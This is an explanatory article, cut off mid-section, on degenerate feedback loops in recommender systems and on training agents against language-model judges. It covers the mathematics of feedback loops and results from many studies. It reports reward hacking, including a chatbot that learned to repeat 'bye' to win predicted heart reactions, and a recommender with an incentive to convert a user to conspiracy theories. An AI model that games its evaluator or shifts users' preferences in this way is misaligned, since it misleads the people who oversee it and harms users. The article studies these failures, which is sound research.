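# Degenerate feedback loops in recommender systems and what they teach about training agents with language-model judges

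## How recommenders and judged agents learn from responses they influence

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items (posts, videos, products) to show a user and learns from what the user does next. Its choices influence the clicks and viewing times it later learns from, which creates a feedback loop. Loosely speaking, the loop is degenerate when it moves the user's interests further and further from where they began.

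Some methods for training language models contain a similar feedback loop. Developers have one model (the agent) attempt a task and a second model (the judge) score the attempts, then adjust the agent so that high-scoring attempts become more common. In some designs, developers also retrain the judge on the agent's writing, so each model learns from material the other helped produce. To counter harmful loops in recommenders, engineers show some items whose appeal is uncertain and use old records to estimate how a different recommender would have performed, and outsiders audit the result. Whether these remedies help with a judged agent depends on how similar the two loops are.

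### One cycle of a recommender

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that serves 1.2 billion members. When a member opens the feed, the system gathers hundreds of candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model predicts, for each candidate, the probability that the member will linger on it past a set time, like it, comment on it or share it. The system combines these predictions into one weighted score for each post, sorts the posts by score, applies some business rules and displays the result. It then logs what the member did with each displayed post.

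Those logs are the next round's training data. LinkedIn's engineers trained their older ranking model on three weeks of feed data and then updated it daily, keeping the displays that drew a click and a random tenth of those that did not. Its successor, also updated daily, uses up to 1,000 of a member's most recent displays and the member's actions. The engineers judge success by engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as time spent and the number of likes, comments and reshares.

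The loop also runs, less obviously, through popularity. The ranking model uses a post's current popularity as an input, and that popularity depends partly on how often the feed has shown the post. Hertel and colleagues needed this input, which improved their predictions of lingering by 2.5% on a standard accuracy measure.

### One cycle of agent training

In reinforcement learning, a program produces an output and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes outputs with higher rewards more likely, without anyone having to supply the right answer. A program's policy is the rule it uses to pick its output, including the probability of each possible output, and recommenders have policies too.

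A computer can work out the reward alone for some tasks, by running unit tests on code or comparing a sum with its known result, but many tasks have no such check. Bansal, Edke and Amer (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, describe a financial services agent that rewrites a client's query before searching a large document collection. Only a subject-matter expert can tell whether the rewrite is good, such experts are scarce, and quality is a matter of degree. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that operate software through its screen, assigns language-model judges to tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules. A judge costs far less than an expert and can score every attempt.

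Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a cycle that is easy to follow. The agent, for instance a small Llama model, receives a user's instruction and writes eight different answers. The judge assigns each answer a quality score from 0 to 9. (Strictly, the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each.) The training program then compares every answer with the others in its group:

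$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. Suppose the eight scores are 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the best answer has an advantage of about +2.1, the worst about −1.4, and the three answers that scored 6 have an advantage of zero. The program raises the probability of the words in answers with positive advantage and lowers it for those with negative advantage, and it limits how much one step can change these probabilities. Liu and colleagues repeated this for up to 1,200 steps.

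Because only how an answer compares with the others in its group counts, the agent moves towards the best of the eight just as readily when all of them are poor. A judge that overrates all eight equally does no harm, but errors that favour one kind of answer over another do.

Liu and colleagues used a fixed judge, which did not change while the agent trained. An adaptive judge changes in response to the agent's outputs, through its weights, prompt or scoring criteria. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gives a reason to use one: as the agent improves, its answers to a given prompt grow closer in quality, and judges are less reliable when answers are similarly good. A judge trained on earlier, more varied answers may therefore give a weaker signal when finer distinctions matter. In a third arrangement, one model writes answers under one prompt and grades them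 under another. The judge is fixed if the grader is a frozen copy, but if the grader shares the agent's current weights, every update to the agent also changes the judge, intentionally or not.

### Two ways to line the systems up

An agent is like a recommender, and its judge is like a user. The agent offers something, the judge reacts, and the agent adjusts. But an adaptive judge also resembles the part of a recommender that predicts what users will like, because developers fit both to data that earlier versions of the system helped to select.

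| In a recommender | With the judge as user | With the judge as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that picks what to show | The agent's policy | The agent's policy |
| Items on display | Sampled answers | Sampled answers |
| Person who reacts | The judge | Whoever or whatever supplies labels for the judge |
| Click or watch time | The judge's score | A label for retraining the judge |
| Model that predicts reactions | No separate part | The adaptive judge |

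Neither comparison is exact. A user's click at least partly reflects the user's own interests, whereas a judge's score estimates something else, such as whether an answer is correct or useful. Treating the judge as the user makes it easy to forget that the aim was never to please the judge. The comparison with a predictor avoids this problem, but it can leave one row of the table empty, because some adaptive judges train on labels they generate themselves, and then no independent party reacts.

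A language-model judge can be compared to a recommender's user or to its predictor, depending on the question. The user comparison applies when we ask whether the tastes of an evaluator (the user or judge who supplies the learning signal) can drift without limit, or what happens when an agent trains against a fixed evaluator. Whether retraining a judge on the agent's output improves it, and whether such retraining can settle on the wrong standard, are questions about the judge as predictor. The remedies divide in the same way. Estimating a new policy's performance from old records treats the judge as a user, because the records pair outputs with reactions. An audit treats the judge as a predictor and checks it against independent ground truth. Exploration, the deliberate choice of outputs whose value is uncertain, belongs to both, since unusual answers reveal what the judge rewards and can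 also reveal where it is wrong, but only if someone other than the judge labels them.

### Four effects that go by one name

"Feedback loop" covers several mechanisms. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and classified the loops by what a decision affects: which people enter the system, their characteristics, what the system measures about them, their outcomes, or the data for the next model. Four effects matter most for comparing recommenders with judged agents.

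The first is selective feedback, in which the system learns about an output only if it chose that output. Pagan and colleagues point out that a hiring algorithm learns how good the people it hired were and nothing about the other applicants. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) report that the ranking models for the short-video feed on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, score hundreds of videos per request but train overwhelmingly on the few that users saw. The models predicted 14.7% more clicks than occurred for categories a user had not met recently, compared with 4.2% more for other categories. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes the same problem. Its logged rewards reflect which images the policy tended to show, so a new model looks worse than it is whenever its choices differ from the policy's. A judged agent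 is better off in one respect, since the judge scores all eight answers and could score eighty, but the judge cannot score the kinds of answers the agent has stopped writing.

Influence is different, because the evaluator itself changes. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, put it into mathematics by treating the recommender and each user as coupled systems. Each has an internal state, a rule for updating it and a rule that turns it into behaviour, and the output of one is the input of the other. Their simplest example concerns boredom. Let $x_t$ be a user's attention span at time $t$, $q_t$ the quality of the recommended video and $w_t$ the watch time:

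$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + q_t, \qquad w_t = q_t\,x_t$$

If quality is held at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality is then cut to 0.5, watch time drops immediately to 1, then falls towards 0.5 over the following rounds because attention declines too. An engineer who measured only the first round would estimate the loss at 1, but the long-run loss is 1.5.

Dean and colleagues require the user's state to change in response to the recommendations. Their definition excludes feedback loops in which the user's tastes stay fixed and only the recommender's estimates of them change. They have human users in mind, but the condition is also useful for distinguishing adaptive judges, which can meet it, from fixed judges, which cannot.

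A system that can influence its evaluator also has an incentive to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which a system can leave a man called Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates exposure at −100, but once he is converted, he rates each further exposure at +100. A recommender that maximises the total of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

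A learner can exploit an evaluator that never changes by finding outputs that score well for the wrong reasons, which in reinforcement learning is called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a hybrid of a recommender and a judged agent, a chatbot whose reward was in part a prediction of which replies users would mark with a heart, the "Love Reaction". Friendly farewells had often earned hearts. As the developers gave the predicted hearts more weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and at the heaviest weight the chatbot sometimes said it repeatedly. This could happen without any change in users' tastes, because the chatbot was exploiting the difference between replies that earn hearts and good answers.

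Refitting, the last of the four, means re-estimating the evaluator, or a model of it, from data the learner produced. LinkedIn does this daily. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, WebRL, a training method for web-browsing agents, also trains its reward model on the agent's own recent attempts, so that fewer of the agent's outputs are unfamiliar enough to fool it. Refitting can correct errors the agent has been exploiting, but it can also build errors into the evaluator. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. The result depends heavily on where the new labels come from. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a study of self-improving robot and driving policies, found that judges inside the loop became less reliable as the loop moved the policy and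 its data away from what the judges had been fitted to.

The effects often occur together but need different fixes. Showing a user something new addresses selective feedback. Having an agent try more kinds of answers does not correct a judge that overrates confident nonsense, and it may lead the agent to find that nonsense sooner.

### Who has compared them

Several papers have compared feedback loops in recommenders and language models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which is about language models entrenching their users' beliefs, calls recommender echo chambers the closest analogy to its subject. *LLM Biases* (2026) argues that recommenders retrained on logs shaped by AI agents will concentrate on a narrow part of the catalogue, and likens this to "model collapse", the decline of language models trained repeatedly on model-written text.

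Others have placed both kinds of system under one theory. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses repeated retraining in general, using watch-time prediction and language models trained on a mixture of real and generated text as examples. Those language models are trained to predict the next word, however, rather than to raise a judge's score. Carroll and colleagues come closer, with a single formalism that covers recommenders trained by reinforcement learning and agents trained against a learned model of human preferences. They find that the recommender has an incentive to change what people want, while the agent may hold people to what they wanted when the preference model was made. Their argument is theoretical, though, and their evaluators are people rather than language models.

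There is less evidence that remedies from recommender systems also work for language models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) comes closest to testing this. It applies a standard recommender technique, scoring a new model by reweighting an old model's answers according to how much more likely the new model was to write them. Across 4,961 prompts and five models, the reweighted scores ranked pairs of models correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Landesberg and Narayan explain that the old model seldom writes the kind of answer the new one would. Generating new answers and scoring them with a judge calibrated against a small set of trusted labels ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

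That result comes from comparing finished models, none of the five trained against the judge. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no experiment that directly tested exploration, counterfactual evaluation or external audits, as used in recommenders, on agents in training with an adaptive judge. For now, the case for borrowing these methods depends on whether the mechanisms in the two settings match.

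## What makes a feedback loop degenerate

In the boredom example, the user's attention fell when the videos got worse and then settled at a new level, but some loops never settle. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens to a single user of a recommender. It depends mostly on whether a reaction makes the same reaction stronger next time.

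### Interest as a moving quantity

At each time step $t$, the recommender shows the user $l$ items. An item can be one video or a whole category, such as football. The user's interest in item $a$ is a number $\mu_t(a)$, which is large and positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. The user's response, a click or no click, changes both the recommender's estimates and the user's own interest. Most recommender theory deals only with the change in the estimates, while Jiang and colleagues concentrated on the change in the user's interest.

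"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" uses a model of user interest to separate two terms that people often treat as synonyms. The paper defines an echo chamber as an effect of the user, whose liking or disliking of an item grows stronger with repeated exposure. A filter bubble is an effect of the system, which selects a limited range of content. To study the echo chamber alone, the paper considers a recommender that shows a single item forever. The system has nothing to select, so any change in interest must come from the user's reaction. Either effect can occur without the other, since a user with fixed tastes can be in a filter bubble, and the interests of a user who is easily reinforced can drift even if items arrive at random.

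Degeneracy means that interest moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. With a finite set of items, Jiang and colleagues measure the distance by

$$\|\mu_t-\mu_0\| = \sqrt{\sum_a \big(\mu_t(a)-\mu_0(a)\big)^2}$$

Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, this distance sooner or later exceeds any given bound ($\limsup_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|=\infty$), though it may fall back afterward. It is strongly degenerate if the distance tends to infinity ($\lim_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|=\infty$), so that interest leaves every bounded range for good.

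### The linear case

The simplest version has one item, no randomness, and a change in interest that depends linearly on the current interest:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

Suppose $b=0$ and the user starts mildly interested, at $\mu_0=0.2$. After $t$ steps the interest is $0.2\,(1+k)^t$. The sigmoid function, $\phi(\mu)=1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, turns interest into a probability of clicking.

| Step | Interest, $k=0.05$ | Click probability | Interest, $k=-0.05$ | Click probability |
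|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 55% | 0.20 | 55% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 63% | 0.07 | 52% |
| 40 | 1.41 | 80% | 0.03 | 51% |
| 60 | 3.74 | 98% | 0.01 | 50% |

The two users differ only in the sign of $k$. With a positive $k$, interest reinforces itself, so a slight preference grows until a click is nearly certain. A slight dislike grows too, and a user who starts at −0.2, with a 45% chance of clicking, ends with a 2% chance. With a negative $k$, the user gets bored and interest fades to nothing.

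The constant $b$ moves the point around which this happens to $-b/k$. For a positive $k$, that point is a tipping point. With $k=0.05$ and $b=-0.02$ it lies at 0.4, so the user who starts at 0.2 is now below it and falls to about −3.3 after 60 steps. For a negative $k$, interest settles at that point, which may be the wrong value even though the loop is stable. The rule that the sign of $k$ decides the outcome has two exceptions. If $k$ is exactly zero, interest drifts by $b$ at every step. If $k$ is below −2, each correction overshoots by more than the last and interest swings ever more widely, which is weak degeneracy.

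Evidence about the sign of $k$ is easy to misread. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) reviewed psychology experiments on repeated exposure in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. In one, people rated pictures of invented products with different proportions, and each further viewing of a shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. The first result seems to show a positive $k$ and the second a negative one.

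However, liking that rises with exposure doesn't establish a positive $k$. Curmei and colleagues model the familiarity effect by moving the user a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the remaining distance towards the item. In one dimension, with the item at position $v$, that gives

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \gamma\,(v-\mu_t)$$

This is the linear equation with $k=-\gamma$ and $b=\gamma v$. If $\gamma=0.05$ and $v=1$, interest climbs from 0.2 to 0.96 in 60 steps and never passes 1. The loop is stable even though every exposure raises interest. $k$ is positive only if the steps grow as interest grows, and we can't tell whether they do from an average gain per viewing.

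### When reactions are partly random

Real users don't react identically every time. Jiang and colleagues therefore let the change in interest depend on chance as well as on its current level:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + f(\mu_t,\xi_t)$$

Here $\xi_t$ is a fresh random number at each step, and $f$ can be almost any function. The paper's first theorem gives conditions for weak degeneracy. It requires a level of interest at or above which the next step always has a nonzero chance of going up, and at or below which it always has a nonzero chance of going down. A continuity condition keeps these chances from approaching zero within a bounded range.

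The proof starts with an arbitrary range from $-B$ to $B$. For some small $\epsilon$, an outward step of size at least $\epsilon$ has probability at least $\epsilon$ from anywhere in the range. About $B/\epsilon$ such steps in a row carry interest out of the range. Such a run may be very unlikely, but there are infinitely many chances for it to happen, so it eventually does with probability 1. Since $B$ was arbitrary, interest eventually exceeds any bound.

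The second theorem gives strong degeneracy under stricter conditions. Steps must have a maximum size, and the average step must be above some positive constant when interest is high enough and below some negative constant when it is low enough. Interest then tends to plus or minus infinity. Jiang and colleagues prove this by splitting the movement into average drift and leftover noise. The noise averages out over time while the drift adds at least a fixed amount per step, so an interest that has gone far enough has a better than even chance of never returning. If it does return, the first theorem guarantees that it will leave again, so eventually it leaves and does not come back.

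Their simulation uses a concrete rule to which both theorems can be applied. The user clicks a displayed item with probability $\phi(\mu)$. A click raises interest by $\delta$, and a display without a click lowers it by $\delta$. The average step is then

$$\delta\,\phi(\mu)-\delta\,\big(1-\phi(\mu)\big) = \delta\tanh(\mu/2) \approx \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\mu \quad\text{for small } \mu$$

Near zero, this is the linear case with $k=\delta/2$. Far from zero, the average step levels off at $\delta$, so interest grows in a straight line rather than exponentially. A positive $\delta$ satisfies the conditions of the second theorem.

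When $\delta$ is negative, a user's interest in an item falls after a click. The first theorem still applies, because a click and a non-click are both possible at every level of interest, but the average step is always towards zero. With $\delta=-0.01$, interest would typically stay within one or two tenths of zero. It would be certain to reach 3 eventually, but this would take so long that no simulation would ever show it. Weak degeneracy therefore requires very little, and strong degeneracy is the one to worry about in practice. The second theorem covers only the items with a positive $\delta$, about half of those in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, although they write that it implies interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity.

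### Five recommenders and one simulated user

The simulation had 100 items, of which the recommender showed five at each of 5,000 steps. The program drew each item's $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 and the user's initial interest in it between −1 and 1. Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the items and averaged the results over 30 runs. They measured the speed of degeneracy as the distance $\|\mu_t-\mu_0\|$ divided by the number of steps. From fastest to slowest, the algorithms were:

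| Algorithm | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | The five items with the largest $\delta$ |
| Oracle | The five items with the highest current interest, which it reads directly from the user |
| Thompson sampling | The five highest random draws from its estimates of each item's click rate, so poorly known items sometimes win |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Items it has never shown, then those with the highest observed click rate plus a bonus for having appeared rarely |
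| Random | Any five items |

The Optimal Oracle changed the user's interests fastest by far. With every algorithm except Random, both the display and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. Random selection also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

Better knowledge of the user goes with faster degeneracy. An accurate predictor shows the items that the user is most likely to click. Those clicks raise the user's interest in the same items, which makes them the best choices again at the next step. Under what Jiang and colleagues call the surfacing assumption, the items in which interest grows fastest are, after enough time, at the top of the ranking. From then on, a recommender that shows the user's favourites also shows the items that degenerate fastest.

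Repetition accounts for much of the difference in speed. In the long run, either oracle shows the same five items at every step, while Random shows any given item once in 20 steps. With typical values of $\delta$, the formulas Jiang and colleagues derive give a long-run speed of about 0.021 per step for the Optimal Oracle and 0.003 for Random. The figure for Random is somewhat too high because the formula also counts items whose negative $\delta$ pulls them back.

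The ordinary Oracle has perfect information about the user's current preferences but none about how those preferences will change. Because it starts from the user's initial favourites, it can get stuck recommending items that reinforce themselves only slowly.

Jiang and colleagues added random noise of up to 10 points in either direction to the Oracle recommender's scores and ran it for 20,000 steps. A little noise sped up degeneracy because by chance the recommender showed items outside the user's initial top five, and some of these reinforced themselves more quickly and took over. As the noise increased beyond that, degeneracy slowed steadily because the choice of items depended less on the user's interests. A little exploration can therefore make a loop worse, though it would take live experiments to find out whether this happens with real users.

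### Adding new items

The effect of catalogue size depends on the algorithm. In runs of 20,000 steps with 10 to 10,000 items, Random, UCB and Thompson sampling degenerated more slowly as the number of items rose, because they spread their displays more widely. Both oracles degenerated faster, because a larger catalogue is more likely to contain items that reinforce themselves strongly.

A catalogue of fixed size, however large, can only delay degeneracy. The recommender must fill five places at every step, so some item must be recommended infinitely often. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested a catalogue that grows according to $m_t = 100 + 5t^{\eta}$, rounded down, for three values of $\eta$. They ran each algorithm for 10,000 steps, averaged ten runs and tracked the largest change in interest in any single item.

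| Algorithm | No growth ($\eta=0$) | 600 items by the end ($\eta=0.5$) | 50,100 items by the end ($\eta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Degenerates | Degenerates | Degenerates |
| Oracle | Degenerates | Degenerates | Degenerates |
| Thompson sampling | Degenerates | Degenerates | Stops |
| UCB | Degenerates | Nearly stops | Stops |
| Random | Degenerates slowly | Stops | Stops |

Adding new items did not stop the oracles from degenerating, because they kept recommending items that already worked. The other three had some tendency to try new items, and UCB had to try them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the best remedy is continuous random exploration together with a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time.

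"Stops" in the middle column could mislead. By the paper's own argument, if a catalogue grows more slowly than time, at least one item must recur forever, so the growth hasn't prevented degeneration for good. It only made each item appear less often. Under Random, an item present from the start would appear about 480 times in 10,000 steps with no growth, about 130 times with $\eta=0.5$ and about six times with $\eta=1$. At a step size of 0.01 or less, 130 displays can't move interest by more than 1.3.

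### What the model leaves out

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge two limitations, that nobody observes interest directly and that the model treats items and users as independent. Curmei and colleagues object to a third, the model's prediction of unlimited interest, which they call implausible. They prove that interest stays bounded in their own user models whatever the recommender shows.

Part of that objection is about the scale used to measure interest. Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold when interest is confined to an open interval, if one stretches the interval over the whole number line. Degeneracy then means that interest approaches an end of the interval, which in the simulation means a click probability that tends to 0 or 1. But Curmei and colleagues also doubt that people end up consuming one type of content almost exclusively, and rescaling doesn't answer this.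 They note that audits of real platforms have not found the extremes that such theories predict.

The theory is hard to check because users' interest is hidden. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023), as on a real platform, the recommender receives only a reward such as clicks or viewing time, while the user's opinion stays private. Clicks are a poor way to detect divergence because an interest of 5 already gives a click probability of 99.3%, so a rise from 5 to 50 would barely show in the logs. The early phase, when click probability rises from 55% to 80%, might be observable, but other things can cause that rise too.

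That model also updates the user's opinion differently, as a weighted average of the initial opinion, the current one and the recommendation. If the recommendation stays fixed, this is the linear equation with a negative $k$, and the initial opinion always pulls later opinions toward it.

*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) extends this kind of model to many users and linked topics, which removes the independence assumption. Each opinion responds to the user's neighbours, the user's starting point, the recommendation and the user's opinions on related topics. Without recommendations, all the opinions settle, so any runaway movement must involve the recommender. In Jiang's model, by contrast, the user can degenerate without any selection.

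A recommender with several users can also cause problems that a single-user model can't represent. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) models users whose preferences move towards whatever they are shown, and a recommender that wrongly assumes those preferences are fixed. Under some conditions the recommender still learned what the population liked, but algorithms that explored less could polarise the users. These users are only drawn towards recommendations, much as in the familiarity effect, so polarisation doesn't require the self-reinforcing interest of a positive $k$. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) summarises an earlier single-user model that also produced increasingly extreme opinions, which in turn raised engagement.

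Jiang's theorems are therefore best read as conditional. If a user's reactions reinforce themselves and the recommender keeps showing the item, the user's interest in it moves without limit from where it started. The theorems can't establish that real users react this way, and the alternatives are at least as plausible.

### When a judge's scores would follow the same equation

To apply the model to a judged agent, let $\mu_t(a)$ be the judge's score for some kind of answer $a$, such as long answers with many headings. For the scores to degenerate strongly, three things would have to hold. The agent must keep writing such answers, which training makes likely if they score well. The judge must change as a result. And the change must push in the direction of the judge's existing opinion, so that favoured kinds of answers gain and disfavoured kinds lose, by steps that don't fade away. (On a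 scale from 0 to 9 the scores can't diverge literally, but they can pile up at the ends.)

A fixed judge does not meet the second condition. Its score for a given answer doesn't change, so $k$ and $b$ are both zero. The agent may still write a narrower range of answers, which is a filter bubble without an echo chamber. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for a fixed judge that loses agreement with the intended human standard because the cases it scores have changed. This is not drift in Jiang's sense, because the scoring rule hasn't changed.

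At the other extreme is a model that rewards itself for being confident. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop in which an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. Each round of training seeks the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the penalty has weight $1/k$, the ideal new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ raises each old probability to the power $1+k$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For any two answers $y$ and $y'$, this gives

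$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y')} = (1+k)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}$$

This is Jiang's linear equation with $b=0$, and $k$ is always positive. The numbers in the table also apply here. Suppose the model has two possible answers, with probabilities of 55% and 45%, a log ratio of 0.2. With $k=0.05$, the 55% answer reaches 98% after 60 rounds, whether or not it is correct.

Fu and colleagues present the same movement as desirable. They prove that after repeated rounds the model puts most of its probability on its own preferred answer, even if it started with little confidence in it. This is consistent with Jiang, because when a probability converges to 1, the corresponding log ratio goes to infinity. But the guarantee concerns only the model's confidence in its preferred answer, so calling the result stability makes it sound more reassuring than it is.

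Training experiments mostly match the equation. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using the same kind of score, averaged over the answer's length. In 22 cases the model grew more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, training changed whether its answer was correct. Some exceptions are expected because the equation describes an ideal update over all possible answers, while this training used eight sampled attempts per round.

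He and colleagues also analyse rewards based on majority voting, where an attempt earns 1 if it agrees with the model's most common answer and 0 otherwise. A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor every round, so the log-odds rise by a constant amount. This resembles the condition in Jiang's second theorem, with a steady push away from the tipping point on either side.

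These rewards come from probabilities and vote counts, whereas a typical language-model judge reads an answer and writes a verdict. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is the closest test of such a judge. One Llama model wrote answers, scored them out of 5, and compared pairs of its own judgments to decide which was better. Its developers trained it on the winning judgments for two rounds, then had it score answers from the original model. The mean score it gave those answers rose from 4.1 before training to more than 4.7 after.

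Jiang and colleagues isolate an echo chamber in almost the same way, by keeping the source of the answers fixed, so this is good evidence that the judge itself changed. The mechanism also looks self-reinforcing. When the model compared two judgments with different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. But two rounds are too few to tell a positive $k$ from a constant upward push, and the developers stopped training the judge after the second. Over the whole procedure, the agent's win rate on a standard test of instruction following also rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. An equal rise in all scores does little harm until they get so close to the maximum that the judge can no longer separate good answers from better ones.

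Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate what it takes to change the sign of $k$ in a simplified case. The model chooses among $n$ answers and earns a reward for agreeing with its other attempts, while a second term of strength $c$ pulls all the answers towards equal probability. When the probabilities are nearly equal, an answer's lead grows at a rate proportional to $1/n - c$, which corresponds to $k$. With ten answers, a $c$ below 0.1 lets one answer take over, almost always the one that led at the start. Above about 0.28, the probabilities always even out. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. If the leader begins with 20% and the rest are equal, $c$ must exceed 0.18 to keep its lead from growing. The required strength rises as the leader's share grows towards one half, so a weaker term is enough if it is applied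 early.

That pull treats all answers alike, so it can preserve a correct minority answer but can't make it overtake a more common wrong one. To do that, the loop needs an anchor, a source of truth that training can't influence, such as a checked answer or a fresh human label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) suggests how much an anchor could help. A model that learned from its own majority votes improved at first, then deteriorated quickly as the votes became less accurate. Performance stabilised when the researchers removed the wrong votes from the training signal, which they could do only because they had the correct answers.

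## Whether real recommenders narrow what people choose

Jiang's theorems do not establish whether recommenders narrow what real people choose. Other researchers have looked for narrowing in simulations, listening records and experiments with up to hundreds of thousands of users. Their results seem to conflict, partly because "narrowing" can refer to several quantities.

### Four quantities

Individual diversity is the variety within one person's choices, and collective diversity is the variety within everyone's choices combined. Concentration is the share of all consumption that goes to the most popular items. User similarity is the overlap between different people's choices. Researchers often measure it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two people have both chosen divided by the number at least one of them has chosen.

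In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues give an example with four users and four items. Each user initially consumes a different item, then a recommender leads all four to consume A and B. Each user's choices become more varied, but the group now consumes only two items instead of four. The last two rows of this table add further cases.

| What the four users consume | Items per person | Different items overall | Share of the top item | Average Jaccard index |
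|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C; D | 1 | 4 | 25% | 0 |
| AB; AB; AB; AB | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| AB; BC; CD; DA | 2 | 4 | 25% | 0.22 |
| AB; AC; AD; AB | 2 | 4 | 50% | 0.44 |

In the third row, each user has more variety than in the first and the population has the same amount, although users' choices now overlap a little. In the fourth row, users still consume all four items, but half of all consumption goes to A.

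Researchers use measures such as the Gini coefficient to account for how often people choose each item. It is 0 when people choose every item equally often and approaches 1 when they nearly always choose the same one, so a higher value means less diversity. These measures don't reflect how similar the items are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that someone who alternates between two Beatles songs gets the same score as someone who alternates between funk and Gregorian chant. Their measure places songs that often appear on the same playlists close together in a 40-dimensional space, then calculates how tightly a listener's songs cluster.

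### Retraining on influenced choices

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Each item has a true utility for each user, between 0 and 1. The user knows about 98% of this utility in advance, and the recommender knows none of it. At every step, ten new items arrive and each user picks one item they haven't consumed before. Users multiply each item's known utility by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is its place in the ranking, and choose the item with the highest result. To be chosen over the first item, the tenth must therefore have more than six times its known utility. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other ranking factors too.

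Some similarity between users is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. For each recommender, Chaney and colleagues therefore counted only the overlap beyond what an ideal recommender, which ranks items by their true utility, produced. They paired each user with the person whose profile in the recommender's model was most similar, then compared the pair's Jaccard index with its value under the ideal recommender.

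In one version, the recommender collected data for 50 steps, trained once and ran for another 50. Overlap rose slightly above the ideal level after training and then returned to it. In the other version, the recommender collected data for ten steps and then retrained at each of the remaining 90. Overlap kept growing under all four realistic recommenders, without a matching gain in utility. The users who got the least utility relative to the ideal tended to overlap most with their nearest neighbour. When Chaney and colleagues paired users at random instead, a recommender based purely on popularity made them most alike.

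Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt this simulation from the published description to test *T-RECS*, their simulation software. They ran 400 trials per recommender, compared with ten by Chaney and colleagues, and got qualitatively similar results.

The finding is about similarity between users, not the diversity of what each user consumes. Every user consumes exactly one new item per step, so the number of different items per person is the same under every recommender. The recommenders also differ in more than whether they retrain. The one that trains once has five times as many steps of initial data, and it never recommends items that arrive later, which users encounter only through random insertions. These differences could explain some of the gap in overlap.

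### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started with real records of 1,021 Amazon customers buying 1,448 kinds of product and 366 users of the music service Last.fm listening to 9,254 artists. They then simulated two years of further choices under eight recommenders, retraining each one every month. Simulated users could choose the same product or artist repeatedly.

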